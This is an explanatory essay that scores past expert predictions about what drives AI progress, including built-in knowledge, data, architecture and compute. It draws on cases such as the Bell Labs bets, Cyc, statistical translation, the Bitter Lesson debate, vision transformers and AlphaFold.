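# Expert predictions about what drives AI progress, and how they fared

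## What counts as a prediction about an ingredient, and how to score it

Since the 1950s, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have disagreed about what makes AI systems better. Some expected progress to come from writing human knowledge into programs, others from better designs for learning systems, more training examples, different training methods or faster computers. Many recorded their views in papers, surveys and bets, and enough of the deadlines have passed that we can compare their forecasts with what happened.

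An ingredient is anything a developer can vary to make an AI system better. A prediction about an ingredient links it to an outcome. For example, someone might predict that machines will never translate well without hand-written grammar, or that larger networks will be enough.

### The ingredients of a digit reader

A neural network that reads handwritten digits takes in a small grey picture, stored as a grid of brightness values. It turns those values into ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9, by passing them through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers (the weights), adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights start out random, so the first scores are useless. In training, the computer compares the scores for a picture with the right answer and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A procedure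 called backpropagation works out those shifts layer by layer, from the output back to the input. The measure of success is the share of new pictures that the trained network misreads.

AT&T's Bell Labs in New Jersey built machines of this kind. Law's *Bell Labs and the 'neural' network, 1986–1996* describes how one department there curated thousands of digit images from the US Postal Service. Yann LeCun, a French computer scientist who joined in 1988, told Tom Mitchell in the podcast *Machine Learning* that the lab's collection of about 7,000 digits was considered huge. He said that within two months his network had beaten every earlier result on it.

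The collection is the *data*. More pictures, or more varied ones, expose the network to more ways of writing a 7.

*Architecture* is the fixed layout of a network's computations, as distinct from the weights it learns. In the simplest layout, every unit in the first layer connects to every point of the picture, so a network that has learned to detect a stroke at the top left has to learn it again at the bottom right. LeCun's convolutional network slides one small set of weights across the whole picture, so a stroke detector learned in one place works everywhere. This layout contains a *prior*, or inductive bias, which is an assumption, present before the system sees any data, that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Here the assumption is that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The transformer, an architecture from 2017, builds in weaker assumptions about position.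 It combines information from different parts of the input using "attention", a learned weighting of how much each part matters to the others.

*Built-in knowledge* can go much further than that. A programmer can write a rule that an 8 has two closed loops, or can tell the system which distortions to ignore. LeCun's colleague Patrice Simard took the second approach, using a training method that penalised a network whenever a slight rotation or shift of the digit changed its output. LeCun told Mitchell that the method helped convolutional networks a little and unstructured networks quite a lot. This is probably because the convolutional layout already supplied part of the same knowledge. Ingredients can substitute for one another, which is one reason arguments about which of them was responsible for a result tend to last a long time.

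Researchers also build knowledge into systems without announcing it. *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores* (Liu, 2024) excerpts an interview in which Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, called the early digit-recognition work "over-engineered". He remembered researchers discussing what change to make for sample number 347. He still thought the approach was better than its rivals at the time.

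The *training signal* is the information about success that the system receives during training. In the Bell Labs case, a person had labeled each picture with the right digit, and those labels were the signal. Self-supervised learning needs no such labels, because the answers come from the data. For example, one could cover part of each picture and train the network to fill it in. In reinforcement learning, the system would name a digit and receive a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong, without seeing the correct answer.

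*Algorithms* are the procedures of training, such as the rule for adjusting weights and the choice of their starting values. *Compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run the system. If scoring one picture takes 100,000 operations and working out the corrections takes another 200,000, then twenty passes through 5,000 pictures take 300,000 × 5,000 × 20, or 30 billion operations. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, so an algorithm that reaches the same error rate with half as many operations doubles the effective compute of the same computer.

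*Scaling* means enlarging the network, data and compute together while keeping the method largely the same. A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how much this reduces error. In the simplest version, the error E depends on the number of examples D as E = a × D⁻ᵇ, where a and b are constants estimated from experiments. If b is 0.3, ten times the data halves the error, so a program that misread 4% of digits after training on 5,000 pictures would misread 2% after 50,000 and 1% after 500,000. Error followed curves of this form in 2017 measurements on translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Better architectures lowered a but didn't change b, which sets the steepness of the curve.

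### Three kinds of claim, and what refutes them

A *necessity claim* is a prediction that some goal cannot be reached without a given ingredient. One success without the ingredient refutes it. LeCun describes one such claim that he, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others believed around 2007. They thought that very deep networks (those with many layers) first had to be trained layer by layer without labels before backpropagation could do anything useful with them. Researchers later refuted this by training deep networks from start to finish with labels alone, after changing the units' response function and a few other details.

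The wording of a necessity claim determines which successes count against it. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber's history of the field, reports that a convolutional network set a digit-reading record in 2003 without a first phase of unsupervised training. But that network had few layers, so it did not refute the claim that very deep networks need such a phase. "Built-in knowledge" is similarly ambiguous, because someone who says that vision requires it can point to convolution, while someone who denies this can point to the learned weights. A single counterexample can refute a necessity claim only if the claimant specifies in advance what would count as doing without the ingredient.

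A *sufficiency claim* is a prediction that more of a given ingredient will be enough to reach some goal. Reaching the goal that way confirms the claim, but failing to reach it is weaker evidence against the claim, because a defender can always say the amount was still too small. Sometimes the defender is right. Norvig recalls that he and his fellow students at Berkeley in the early 1980s built a network after hearing Hinton speak, gave it a first real problem, ran it overnight and then for another day, and gave up when it did not converge. He guessed that it would have taken five seconds with the computing power of 2021. The failure was mostly evidence that the machine was too slow, though it looked like evidence against the method. To be refutable, a sufficiency claim needs to specify an amount or a date. It could predict, for example, that a given amount of compute will achieve a given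 error rate by a given year.

A claim that an ingredient is necessary can be settled only if it is false, when a system succeeds without that ingredient, whereas a claim that more of an ingredient will be enough is settled when it proves true or misses a deadline, if it had one. A list of settled cases will therefore make people who said "you will need X" look worse than they were, and people who said "more will do" look better. This bias favours enthusiasts for scale, so a history of AI that reads like a string of defeats for sceptics may overstate how often they were wrong.

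A *comparative claim* is a prediction that one ingredient or method will do better than another by a stated date. These claims are the best suited to scoring because either side can turn out to be better, and the date for checking is known. Examples include a bet for a gelato about learning without labels and a bet about whether transformers will still lead in 2027. Bell Labs could settle such claims about digit recognition. *Learning Algorithms For Classification* (Le Cun, Jackel and colleagues, 1995) compared several learning methods on that task.

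A loose opinion usually loses some of its meaning when it is turned into a comparative claim. In *Place Your Bets*, Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues took the question of whether machine learning would outgrow human labelling and turned it into a bet that the percentage of machine learning papers at three conferences that use human-labelled data would be lower in 2025 than in an earlier year. Anyone can check this by counting papers, but companies could go on buying labels in enormous quantities while academics lost interest in them. The bet would then come out "yes" even though machine learning still relied on human labelling.

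### Putting a number on confidence

The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, distinguishes a cautious forecaster from a reckless one, whereas marking forecasts only as right or wrong does not. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a natural benchmark for forecasters to beat on yes-or-no questions.

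Because the error is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 20% has an expected score of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, where lower is better. A forecaster who says "never" has a worse expected score of 0.20, because one time in five the penalty is a full point. Necessity claims in AI have often been "never" forecasts of this kind.

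### The Bell Labs bets of 1995

Larry Jackel ran the department where LeCun worked. Vladimir Vapnik, a mathematician in the same department, worked on a rival approach, the support vector machine. Guyon, who recounts its invention in *Data Mining History* (2016), calls the group "very stimulating and competitive". A support vector machine classifies a new digit by measuring its similarity to selected training examples, and it places the boundary between classes to leave the widest possible margin on either side. It learns only one layer of weights, on top of fixed features, but it came with a mathematical theory of why it should work on new data. Neural networks had no comparable theory.

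In 1995 the two men wrote down two bets, each for a fancy dinner, and LeCun signed as witness.

- Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand theoretically why big neural networks trained on large data sets work well. Understanding meant clear conditions and bounds, that is, proven limits on the error and a statement of when they hold. Vapnik bet against it, and added that if he found the theory himself, he would win anyway.
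- Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody in his right mind would still use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. Jackel bet against it.

Jackel lost the first bet because no such theory existed in 2000, and it was still missing long afterwards. In 2016 researchers replaced the labels of training pictures with random ones and found that standard image networks could still learn them, with only slightly longer training. The networks even fitted pictures of pure noise. Classical bounds rest on showing that a learning system is too limited to memorise arbitrary answers. These networks could memorise them, yet they did well on new pictures when trained with true labels.

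Vapnik lost the second bet. A single sensible user was enough to disprove "nobody", and there were several, including the bet's witness, LeCun, who had restarted his research on neural networks in 2002. In 2003, a convolutional network trained by backpropagation held the record for digit recognition, misreading 0.4% of digits, compared with 0.7% for a standard network. The technology had also been used outside the laboratory. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* cites an estimate that LeCun's system at one point read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States.

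Neither man stated a probability, so we can only partly recover their Brier scores. Accepting a bet at even stakes makes sense if one thinks the chance of winning is above 50%, so each losing forecast would score above 0.25, which is worse than a forecast of 50%. The score would be 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.81 at 90%. Each man was also right to doubt the other's forecast.

Whether Vapnik was wrong depends heavily on how the bet was worded. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* says that support vector machines and other non-neural methods dominated many practical applications in the decade around 2000, and LeCun remembers neural networks as a "topic of mockery" among machine learning researchers. If the bet had been about neural networks' share of conference papers, Vapnik would probably have won.

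Hinton, who showed the signed bet in a lecture years later, thought that both men had misjudged what was holding the networks back. He attributed the decline of backpropagation in the 1990s to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, whereas the popular explanation was that it could not make good use of several layers. He also said that researchers had set the initial weights too small, so the correction signal died out on its way back through the layers. Retellings tend to leave out this third cause, which was a fault in the algorithm that more data alone would not have fixed.

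LeCun says instead that the networks already worked very well, and that the field left them because their theory was unsatisfactory and other methods were easier to analyse. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem. Reading digits is a small problem, and a few thousand pictures and a 1989 computer were enough for it. Understanding AI notes that the same networks struggled on larger and more complex images, and there the shortage of compute and data that Hinton describes was real. Theory, the subject of Jackel's bet, seems to have affected what researchers chose to work on much more than what the networks could do.

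### Who keeps the record

Signed bets with a witness are rare. Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, in *Betting on Bets*, spent three years asking AI researchers for scientific bets to publish in a magazine column. Everyone liked the idea, but almost nobody offered a bet. The surviving record is mostly remarks that people remembered, and people remember the embarrassing ones. Liu (2024), in *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks*, gathers pronouncements by Marvin Minsky against large networks, by Noam Chomsky against statistical models of language and by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel against machine translation. These pronouncements are real, and some are spectacularly wrong. But a list of bad forecasts gives no error rate without the total number of forecasts made, and nobody counted the dull, correct ones. Such collections also include Minsky far more often than the mistaken belief in layer-by-layer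 training, which the eventual winners held.

Vague claims are also hard to score because the verdict depends on who tells the story. In Law's account, Bell Labs' researchers and spokespeople borrowed the language of neurophysiology to present their digit readers as reproducing feats of perception. An admirer can say that modern image recognition vindicated them, and a critic can call it hype about a machine for sorting post, because the claims gave no error rate or date to test them against. Even Hinton's diagnosis, though plausible, came after the event and from someone whose side had won. Liu, unusually, concedes that anyone can draw the opposite lessons from the same history, and he states his own bias, that computation conquers all, so that readers can allow for it.

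## Predictions that knowledge or structure must be built in

For much of AI's history, many researchers expected programmers to supply a large part of what a machine would know. Some of their predictions concern written facts and rules, such as a grammar of English, and others concern assumptions built into a learning system, such as the convolution in LeCun's digit reader. The predictions about written knowledge are older, and the most ambitious of them included dates.

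### Cyc

Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started the Cyc project in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He wanted to write down, in a logical language, everything an encyclopedia writer assumes readers already know. One of his examples was that each half of a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Lenat had spent the previous decade on learning programs that made a few interesting discoveries and then stopped making them. He concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already has, so one that starts with almost no knowledge will learn very little.

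In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) planned to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia, which has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long. They estimated that this would take about 150 person-years at one paragraph per person per day, and they gave the project roughly a decade. In autumn 1985 each new article required dozens of new common-sense concepts, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new concept for every ten articles. They said they would rethink the entire project if they could not encode a specimen of each of the 400 or so kinds of article within a few years. If the project succeeded, they expected it to bring "knowledge utilities akin to electric utilities" and programs that discovered new designs on their own.

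By 1989 Cyc held about half a million entries. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected it to hold ten times as many by mid-1990 and a hundred times as many by the end of 1994. He predicted that at roughly that point, letting Cyc learn mostly on its own, partly from online texts, would become cheaper than continuing to enter knowledge by hand. His tongue-in-cheek answer to the title's question was "September 1, 1994". A year later, Lenat and Guha (1990) still argued in *CYC* that the project might conclude within five years.

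Cyc did not meet these predictions. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported about a million hand-written axioms after a person-century of work, and said the team was still "moving toward" the point where Cyc could learn by reading. The count was far below fifty million, partly because the team had changed its representation language. Lenat pointed out that one general rule about occupations can replace a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons". The missed date for independent learning is harder to excuse. Two decades later, a company called Lucid was trying to find customers for Cyc among hospitals and banks, according to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Liu counts 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over 40 years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.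 That is thirteen times the labour estimated in 1985, although the early figure covered only the encyclopedia, and Lenat had raised his estimate to at least 1,000 person-years by 1986.

In 1989 Lenat wrote that he "fully" expected Cyc to set off a renaissance in machine learning. In 1995 he wrote that he and Mary Shepherd had begun "knowing we had little chance of success". A forecaster who really gave Cyc a 10% chance in 1984 would get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but the 1989 forecast is the one Lenat published before the outcome was known.

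Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Lenat's project early on and later joined Google, credits it with techniques for representing context and reasoning at scale, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. The project's users included the CIA and Goldman Sachs. These results are respectable, but Lenat had promised much more.

Lenat was right that broad learning requires broad knowledge, but wrong that people had to enter the knowledge first. In 1995 he offered as evidence the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and the same sentence with "advocated" in place of "feared". The verb determines whether "they" refers to the police or the demonstrators, and Lenat wrote that statistics could not resolve such questions. By 2020 language models, which learn by predicting text, answered about nine in ten items correctly on a standard collection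 of such pairs. Lenat may have meant only simple counts of which words occur together, and he was probably right about those. But that would not justify his claim that machine learning "would probably never scale up".

### Chess, speech and translation

While Lenat's staff were entering knowledge by hand, researchers elsewhere were getting further with less of it. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Rich Sutton, a Canadian pioneer of reinforcement learning, writes in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that the researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of chess were "not good losers"; they said that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. Sutton does not mention that, although search supplied most of Deep Blue's strength, the program judged positions using thousands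 of features that its designers had chosen, some with help from grandmasters. Later programs learned to judge positions instead. AlphaZero, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in 2017, learned by playing against itself, and in 2023 the developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, replaced its hand-written evaluation entirely with a neural network.

From 1971, the American defence research agency ARPA funded competing approaches to speech recognition. Most entrants used templates and hand-written rules. Two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities, and learns those probabilities from recordings. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, calls their approach "clearly the best". Frederick Jelinek was hardly neutral, since he ran IBM's statistical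 speech group, and the system that met ARPA's targets in 1976 was Harpy, which he classes as rule-based.

What Jelinek's group did next mattered more. It chose the word string W that maximises

P(A | W) × P(W),

where A is the recorded sound. The first factor is the probability that someone saying W would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say W at all. Suppose a speaker says "the ship left" and then a word that sounds slightly more like "pork" (0.5) than "port" (0.4). If "port" follows those words once in a hundred times and "pork" once in a hundred thousand, the products are 0.004 and 0.000005, and the machine writes "port" without any rule about ships.

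To estimate P(W), the group counted how often each word followed the previous two in a large body of text. When a three-word sequence had never occurred, they relied partly on counts of pairs and single words. A linguist on loan to the team had offered to write a grammar instead, telling them, "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but he never wrote it. Jelinek's group was "sure" that a grammatical model would do better than counting triples, and in 1987 they paid for a large collection of English sentences with their structure marked. They also tried adding parts of speech to the word predictions, but this did not help.

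When IBM extended the method to translation, using the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament, a conference reviewer rejected the first results in 1988. "The crude force of computers is not science," the reviewer wrote, and everyone had recognised the statistical approach as mistaken by 1950, the reviewer added. The linguist Noam Chomsky had declared in 1969 that the probability of a sentence was a useless notion, and most experts in language processing and AI agreed, according to *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* (Ney, 2012). Some later changed their minds in public. Eugene Charniak, who had spent years on logical models of language, said on receiving a lifetime award that he and many others had followed a "false track" (Brown University, *Charniak gets lifetime award*, 2011).

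Yorick Wilks, a British AI researcher, made the most careful case that purely statistical methods had a limit. In *Stone Soup and the French Room*, Wilks (1994) correctly observed that IBM's purely statistical system had stalled at about 40% of sentences acceptably translated, that its builders were now adding dictionaries and word-form tables, and that SYSTRAN, an older rule-based system, still translated better. He inferred the limit from these facts. He also doubted that anyone could imagine summarising texts or answering questions by statistics alone, and he gave an example he thought no serious statistical method could handle: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall". A translator into French has to know that the women fell, because the French for "several fallen" is marked for gender.

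Language models now do all three things routinely. Wilks had seen how this might happen. He wrote that if a program could predict each word from the previous 75,000 instead of the previous two, generating whole novels would be trivial, but that windows longer than three words were impractical. IBM's system already needed an hour of computing for a ten-word sentence. Models with windows longer than 75,000 words arrived about thirty years later. They have not made good novels trivial to generate, but the limit Wilks had presented as one of language turned out to be one of computing. His forecast was still reasonable for its decade. Google used SYSTRAN until 2007, then switched to its own statistical system, and began moving to neural networks in 2016. In a 2022 survey, language researchers were still evenly divided on whether explicit linguistic structure would be needed.

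### The bitter lesson, and a reply

Sutton turned this history into an argument. He gives four observations as its basis:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

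Their common cause is the falling price of computation. A researcher with a three-year grant plans as if computing power will stay the same, and in that case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But if the price of an operation halves every two years, the same money buys 32 times as many operations after ten years, and methods that can use the extra operations overtake the rest. Sutton concludes that designers should build in only general methods for discovering things and leave out what people have already discovered, including their ideas about space, objects and symmetries.

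The cases are real, but Sutton claims more than they support. He chose four fields in which computation won and did not look for fields in which it lost. "Always" is too strong for the second observation, because parts of speech did not improve Jelinek's predictions. The fourth has no deadline, so a defender can answer any successful hand-built system by saying that it will eventually be overtaken. The vision case fits awkwardly. Sutton notes that modern networks use only "convolution and certain kinds of invariances", but convolution is an idea about space and symmetry, and he tells designers to leave such ideas out.

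Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, replied six days later in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019). He cited convolution, which is at the core of deep learning's most famous success, as an example of human design. He argued that human effort had moved to designing a network for each problem, choosing how to train it, and assembling and labelling enormous collections of examples. He described a vision system that classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know stop signs are red. Designers could build in a stage that recovers an object's true colour under different lighting, or collect pictures until the network learns to do so. Brooks considered the second option "just as much building knowledge in" as the first.

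He also worried about the energy and money that computation required. Self-driving cars used about 2,500 watts for computation, while a brain uses 20. Chips were improving more slowly, and only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks.

Several of Brooks's points have held up. AI companies pay people to write examples, grade answers and devise problems, and the largest training runs are beyond universities' resources. His claim that most problems need a specially designed network has not held up, because the transformer now handles text, images, sound and protein sequences with modest changes. Cost did not stop the field either. Sutton asked which methods end up performing best, while Brooks asked what they require in total, including human ingenuity, so both can be right about the same system. Sutton does not regard today's language models as a clear case of his lesson,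 since they learn from what people have written.

Brooks made one prediction that others could test directly. He wrote that a network without convolution, which would have to learn that objects can appear anywhere in a picture, would need "many orders of magnitude" more computation.

### What the psychologists said was missing

By the mid-2010s, few people expected to enter common sense into a computer by hand, and the debate had moved to what a neural network needed before it saw any data. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) proposed a list based on research with infants and adults. It included intuitive physics (objects persist and do not pass through each other), intuitive psychology (other people have goals and beliefs), and learning by building causal models of the world. To explain how people learn so much from so little data, it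 added compositionality (building new ideas from familiar parts) and learning-to-learn (earlier tasks make later ones easier).

Lake and colleagues limited their claim to machines meant to learn as people do, and said their article had little bearing on AI built without that aim. They also allowed that a network might acquire the ingredients from experience. Their best-known test case was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo from ice floes. DeepMind's 2015 game-playing network had needed hundreds of hours of play on it, compared with about two for a person. In 2021 a system called EfficientZero beat the average human score across 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each. It did so by learning a model of each game and planning with it, much as the article had recommended. It still scored far below a person on Frostbite.

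Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was more combative. His *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten limits of the method and suggested that it "may well be approaching a wall", a warning he renewed in 2022. It also argued that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence. His evidence was good at the time. A network that had mastered the Atari game Breakout failed when experimenters moved the paddle slightly. When other researchers added one misleading sentence to each passage of a reading test, the average accuracy of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%.

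Here is how the specific claims look against the systems of 2025 and 2026.

| Claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus: deep learning has no way to learn a concept from a verbal definition, such as "a schmister is a sister aged between 10 and 21" | Language models apply an invented word correctly after reading one definition | True in 2018, false now |
| Marcus: deep learning needs thousands to billions of examples | A trained model picks up many tasks from a few examples, but only after training on far more text than any person reads | Half right |
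| Marcus: it has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure | Models follow nested clauses and write long programs with deeply nested parts | Wrong as a limit; "natural" is too vague to score |
| Marcus: it struggles with inferences that go beyond the text, such as who leaves in "John promised Mary to leave" | Models answer such questions, and solve problems that need many steps | True in 2018, false now |
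| Marcus: its solutions are superficial and break under small changes | The original examples no longer cause trouble, though researchers keep finding new ones | Too vague to score without an error rate |
| Marcus: it needs other techniques to reach general intelligence | People disagree about what counts as either | Too vague to score |
| Lake and colleagues: human-like learning needs compositionality and learning-to-learn | Networks gained both through training on many related tasks | Right about the need; nobody had to build them in |
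| Lake and colleagues: it needs causal models and intuitive physics and psychology | Models answer many questions about causes, objects and motives; researchers dispute what lies behind the answers | Too vague to score |

Marcus wrote "thus far" in the headings of several of these limits, so strictly he was describing the networks of 2018. Readers took the list as a forecast because he drew a forecast from it. His descriptions were mostly accurate, but his inference failed because it treated weaknesses of the networks of the day as weaknesses of the method. The clearest example is compositionality. In 2017 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks on simple invented commands, such as combinations of "jump" and "twice", and found that the networks failed badly at new combinations, a result Marcus cited. In 2023 the same two researchers took a standard transformer and, without changing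 its architecture, trained it on a long series of small invented languages. It then combined new words about as systematically as people did.

In an essay on innateness, also from 2018, Marcus disputed the claim that AlphaZero had learned chess and Go from a blank slate. He correctly noted that DeepMind had given it the rules, convolution and a tree search for exploring possible moves. DeepMind's next system, MuZero, kept the tree search but learned to predict the course of a game instead of using the rules to look ahead. Marcus then proposed ten things that AI might need from the start, among them objects, causality, sets and operations over variables. Nobody can score that list, because he did not specify a task that a system without them would fail. For example, a defender could either count attention as an "operation over variables" or exclude it.

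### When a prior helps and when it hurts

Marcus conceded that with infinite data and infinite computing, there might be little need for any technique besides deep learning. A prior substitutes for some data, so its value depends on how much data there is. This explains much of the record of these predictions.

Suppose two networks learn the same task from n thousand examples. One has a built-in assumption that is right for most cases and wrong for a few. Its error is 4% + 16%/√n. The other has no such assumption, and its error is 1% + 64%/√n. As n grows, the second term in each formula shrinks toward zero and the first stays the same.

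| Training examples | Error with the prior | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 65% |
| 100,000 | 5.6% | 7.4% |
| 256,000 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10,000,000 | 4.2% | 1.6% |

A prior helps when data is scarce because the network doesn't have to learn what its designer already knew. With a great deal of data, a network without the prior learns the same thing, along with the exceptions that the prior prevents the other network from representing. A researcher who compared the two networks at 1,000 examples would confidently recommend the prior, but that recommendation would be wrong at ten million.

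The curves cross only because the assumption is slightly false. If it were exactly true, the first network's error would be 1% + 16%/√n, which is lower than the other network's for any amount of data. It would always do as well as the other network does with sixteen times the data. The difference in error would shrink towards zero as the data grew, but building in the assumption would never hurt accuracy. It could still not be worth doing if it made each training step take much more compute.

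### Convolution against attention

The vision transformer tested this idea and Brooks's prediction. It cuts a picture into squares of, for example, 16 by 16 pixels, turns each square into a list of numbers, and relates the squares to one another through attention. The designer still supplies the grid, but the network has to learn that neighbouring squares tend to belong together.

In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained vision transformers of several sizes on labelled pictures and measured their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. After training on 1.3 million pictures, a large version got about 77% right, a few points worse than convolutional networks of similar size and slightly worse than a smaller vision transformer. With 14 million pictures it reached about 85%, and with 300 million about 88%. The largest version scored 88.6%, while a leading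 convolutional network trained on the same 300 million pictures scored 87.5% and used about four times as much training compute. When the team trained both kinds of network on subsets of those pictures, the transformers were less accurate than the convolutional networks with 9 million pictures but more accurate with 90 million or more.

The curves crossed, and learning without convolution did not require many orders of magnitude more resources. But some of the early gap came from the training method. Within months, researchers at Facebook got a vision transformer to about 82% on the 1.3 million pictures alone, largely by cropping, distorting and blending the pictures much more aggressively. Brooks could fairly claim this as support for his other point, since somebody had to decide that a mirrored dog is still a dog and put that knowledge into the data instead of the network.

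A 2023 result weakened the evidence that vision transformers overtake convolutional networks at large scale. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures, using about as much compute as others had used for vision transformers. Error on unseen pictures followed a smooth scaling law, and the best network reached 90.4% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as vision transformers trained with comparable compute. If convolution imposed a higher floor on error, four billion pictures were not enough to reveal it. The result also counts against a warning by Hinton and his co-authors, quoted by Marcus, that inefficiencies in convolutional networks "may lead to their demise". On this evidence, convolution is neither necessary nor harmful at large scale, and the choice between the two designs mattered much less than the amount of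 data and compute.

### Proteins, symmetry and proof

The best evidence for built-in structure comes from science, where data is often scarce and some assumptions are exactly true. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts that shape. In the field's 2020 blind contest, its typical error in the position of the chain was about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best entry. Its designers had fewer than 200,000 known structures to train on, and they built in a good deal of geometry. One part of the network updated its estimates for pairs of amino acids in triangles, because no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two together. Another part was equivariant, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way.

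AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, also covers other molecules, such as drugs and DNA. Its designers kept the triangles but dropped the equivariance. The new network starts from randomly scattered atoms and moves them into place step by step, and it learns from randomly rotated training examples that orientation is irrelevant. The old machinery particularly suited amino acids, and a plainer network was easier to extend to other molecules. A drawback of the change is that AlphaFold 3 sometimes produces a molecule in mirror image or puts atoms on top of each other. The equivariant part may never have contributed much, since accuracy fell only slightly when the AlphaFold 2 team removed just its rotation-respecting attention. Dropping it may therefore not be a strong example of the bitter lesson.

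*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, a 2024 paper from Qualcomm, tested the question more directly. The team trained an equivariant transformer and an ordinary one to predict how rigid objects move and collide. With limited data, the equivariant network learned more from each example, though the ordinary one could catch up if it trained for long enough on randomly rotated copies. When compute was the limit, the equivariant network did better at every compute budget they tried. This is the expected result for a true prior, since the laws of motion are the same in every direction. It is less clear whether the advantage would hold for a commercial system, because the team measured compute by counting arithmetic operations, and specialised layers often run more slowly on standard chips than their operation count suggests.

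In mathematics, a different kind of built-in structure is a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from explicit, hand-written logical rules. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof combined Lean with a language model. The model proposed steps, Lean rejected the invalid ones, and the accepted proofs served as a reward for further training. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, equivalent to a silver medal. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of six problems at the next Olympiad in ordinary written English without a checker, so a checker was not necessary for that goal. It remains useful for long machine-written proofs that no one has time to read. Marcus counts combinations like AlphaProof as the hybrids he had asked for. A follower of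 Sutton could answer that Lean is like the rules of chess, because it determines what counts as a win but the model must still work out how to win.

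## Predictions about how much data is needed and of what kind

How much built-in knowledge helps a system depends on how much data the system has to learn from. Anyone predicting which methods would work best was therefore also predicting how much data would be available, often without realizing it. For a long time, most researchers treated that amount as fixed.

### A billion words

In 2001, language-processing researchers typically trained their systems on a million words or less and competed by refining the learning method. Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft wanted a better grammar checker, and they decided to test whether more text would help before trying more sophisticated methods.

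In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the task of choosing between words that people confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". Nobody has to label examples for this task by hand, because the experimenter can remove the word from a well-edited sentence and use it as the right answer. Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task. They trained several standard methods on increasingly large portions of it and tested them on a million words of the *Wall Street Journal*.

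Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and each tenfold increase in text added roughly the same number of percentage points. A companion paper by Banko and Brill, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, first plotted accuracy up to one million words on a linear scale, where it seemed to level off. Researchers who had seen only that part of the curve had good reason to think that more text would help little.

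The companion paper also compared five methods. The simplest chose whichever candidate had appeared most often between the two words on either side of the gap. If it had no examples of that pair, it used only the word before the gap, and failing that, only the word after. This method was among the best of the five with a million words but the worst with a billion. The worst method with about 20 million words beat the best method with one million.

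The change in ranking in this work means that the choice of method still mattered at a billion words, but comparisons at a million words were a poor guide to which method to choose. This differs a bit from the claim that data beats algorithms, which people often cite the work to prove. Choosing a method based on small-scale comparisons is the same mistake as recommending a prior after testing it only on small data sets.

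More text would not have fixed every error, either. Banko and Brill examined a sample of one method's errors after training it on the full billion words. They judged that more data could correct 57% of them, because an informative neighbouring word had never appeared in training, but that it could not correct another 42%. In one example, departments "evaluate weather reports" several times a day, and "whether" would fit the nearby words just as well. Getting this right requires using more of the sentence, which transformers can do but this method could not, however much text it was trained on.

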